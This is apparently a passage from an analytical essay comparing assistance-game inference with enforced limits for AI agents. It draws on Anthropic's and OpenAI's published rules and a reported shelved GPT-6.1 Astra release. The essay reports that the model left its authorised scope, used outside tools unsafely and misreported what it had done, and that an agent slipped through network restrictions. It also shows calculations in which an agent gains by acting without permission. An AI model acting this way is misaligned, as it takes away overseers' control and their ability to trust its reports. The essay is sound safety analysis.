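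*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic wrote for its AI model, relies more on judgement. Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and ask for clarification when there is "genuine ambiguity". If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but need not fix them. Anthropic says clear rules are more predictable but often don't account for unforeseen situations, so it prefers them mainly where errors are severe or individual judgement may be unreliable. It treats human oversight differently from ordinary requests. Claude should not undermine that oversight even when confident in its own reasoning, which comes close to excluding shutdown from the calculation. However, this priority isn't a strict ranking like the one Benavoli and colleagues propose, because Anthropic wants Claude to weigh its priorities together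 unless a hard constraint applies.

Both companies worry about their models asking too many questions. Anthropic lists unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks among the behaviours that make Claude annoying and less useful. OpenAI is concerned that users who have to confirm trivial actions will start to confirm everything out of habit.

In the off-switch game, approving requests without reading them reduces the value of asking. If an action has a 90% chance of being good, a careful person raises the expected value from 7 to 9 by deciding for herself. Suppose each request takes up 0.5 worth of her time, and she approves a share r of them unread. Asking is then worth 8.5 − 2r, so if r is more than three quarters, the agent does better by acting without asking. Her unread approvals still go into the log, and anyone who checks later will think that a person reviewed those actions.

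None of these written rules is a posterior. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have goals much like those of an average, reasonable person, which is somewhat like a prior but contains no probabilities. Training on such rules can give a model good habits, such as asking before it deletes files, but these habits needn't involve probabilities over what the user wants. They may still be useful, though an engineer can't inspect them for overconfidence or use them to predict what the model will do in an unfamiliar case.

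The rules also don't show how models actually behave. OpenAI says that its production models don't yet fully match the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI has published an evaluation of how well its models comply, with prompts covering every part of the *Model Spec* that concerns text-only conversations. OpenAI measures agentic behaviour, where a model uses tools and takes actions, internally and with other tests. A customer therefore can't learn from the published scores how often an agent asks before it acts or stays within its scope.

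### An autonomous agent with broad network access

An agent that can reach most of the internet faces more kinds of uncertainty than the coding agent does. It may not know what the user wants, what the owner of each computer permits, or what its own requests will do. A posterior over the user's objectives covers only the first of these. If the user wants data from someone else's server, an agent that infers her wishes perfectly has a reason to take it, even without the owner's permission.

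Scale is also a problem. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 network requests in one job, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a limit because the agent misjudged it. The agent will break about ten limits on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance that it breaks none is about 1 in 22,000. If a person had to review every request at ten seconds each, she would need almost 28 hours, and she would stop reading them long before the end.

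The agent should work inside limits that software enforces, such as a list of addresses it can reach, and should ask only when it needs to go beyond them. OpenAI's rules also restrict what an agent can do on its own. They forbid hacking, deception, acquiring resources and creating sub-agents unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises it, and they require any sub-agents to keep to the same scope and obey the same orders to stop. The agent can still use inference within its limits to choose which permitted source to search or to judge when the request is too vague to continue, but it shouldn't use inference to set those limits.

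OpenAI does not allow an agent to leave its scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. An assistance game has no such rule unless the designers add one, because a missing authorisation matters only through its effect on reward. Suppose an outside tool would save the user 30 minutes, but there is a 1% chance that she would object and lose 60 minutes instead. Asking her first takes two minutes. Using the tool without asking saves an expected 0.99 × 30 − 0.01 × 60 = 29.1 minutes, while asking first saves 0.99 × 30 − 2 = 27.7, so an agent with an exact posterior would use the tool without permission. A large penalty for unauthorised actions would have the same weakness as a large bonus for accepting shutdown.

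### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks with less human help, in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model also failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

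Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports that the model could continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. The model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it work past obstacles.

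These accounts come from a Wall Street Journal report. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the Wall Street Journal didn't identify them. The accounts don't establish how often the model overstepped its limits or how testers had explained them to it, and OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause.

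Whether uncertainty about the user's wishes would have helped depends on that cause. If the model wrongly predicted that users would approve of what it did, a better-calibrated estimate would have favored checking with the user first, and assistance games are designed for this case. But if training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks whether or not the user approved, it could have gone ahead even after predicting the user's wishes correctly. When a model loses track of a limit halfway through a long task, a check outside the model would probably help more than a posterior over the user's wishes.

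According to Digital Trends, users had set the limits. If testers stated them clearly, the model had little to infer about permission, which is some evidence against the first explanation. That explanation remains possible, because even an explicit limit can leave doubt about whether it covers a particular tool.

The inaccurate reports are harder to attribute to bad inference about what users want, and they would also undermine good inference. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the user minds it using outside tools. If someone who minded would object 90% of the time, and the agent uses a tool without her objecting, the probability that she minds falls to about 9%. After a second silence, it falls to about 1%. But if the agent left the tools out of its reports, her silence is no evidence because she didn't know about them, so an assistant that learns from corrections has to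 tell people what it did.

Better uncertainty estimates might have prevented some of the reported behaviour, but the public accounts don't show how much. OpenAI withheld the model because it fell below the required standard in testing, a decision that didn't require knowing why the model overstepped.

### Where should the effort go?

People who agree on all this can still disagree about what researchers should work on next.

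The argument for investing in assistance-style training now begins with the many ambiguous requests that agents already handle. Rules and scopes don't remove the need for inference, because someone has to decide what to put in them. OpenAI wants a scope to resolve the most consequential uncertainties about the user's goals without interrupting her unnecessarily. Choosing which uncertainties to resolve is the same value-of-information problem that REVOIR tries to solve.

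Better inference could also ease the trade-off that Jain described. Suppose users want an agent to work around an obstacle nine times in ten. An agent that always continues oversteps in the tenth case, and one that always stops does so needlessly in the other nine. Making the agent more likely to stop in every case reduces the first error but increases the second. To reduce both, the agent has to tell the cases apart, which requires some information about what the user wants. Companies that start using such inference now would also collect evidence about real users that more capable assistants will need later.

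The opposing argument is that people most need protection when the posterior is wrong or when the system never computed one. Access limits, monitoring and tests of what a trained network does can work in those cases, and also when the user means harm. Companies already have a commercial reason to build assistants that are good at guessing what users want, so a safety researcher may add more by working on something the market neglects. This last point is only partly convincing, because the market rewards assistants that guess well and rarely interrupt, while a question that prevents a rare disaster gets little attention.

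The risk of false assurance is a better reason for caution. If an assistant asks sensible questions about hotels and breakfasts, a manager may think it is careful and give it wider access. But even for tasks of the same kind, a thousand tasks without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At 10,000 tasks a day, a 0.3% rate would mean 30 failures a day. A record of success on one kind of task is hardly evidence at all about a different kind, such as running commands on other people's computers. An explicit posterior could make the false assurance worse, because a precise number looks more trustworthy than a habit of asking questions.

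Methods that don't use a posterior over human objectives, such as network restrictions, can also fail. Digital Trends reports that an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and that OpenAI then stopped the affected training run. New containment products from Nvidia might help with such gaps, but OpenAI would still have to fix how its models behave within the restrictions.

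The case for assistance-style training seems stronger for everyday ambiguity in reversible work, where goals are limited, mistakes do little harm, and designers can check the results on real users. For irreversible actions and actions that affect other people's systems, enforced limits should come first, because nobody can collect enough evidence to trust a posterior over the user's objectives. The choice is harder for research on frontier agents, which do both kinds of work. The little that is public about GPT-6.1 Astra slightly favours putting enforced limits first. OpenAI's complaint was that the model didn't keep to its limits or report its work reliably, and a model could fail at both while understanding its user very well.
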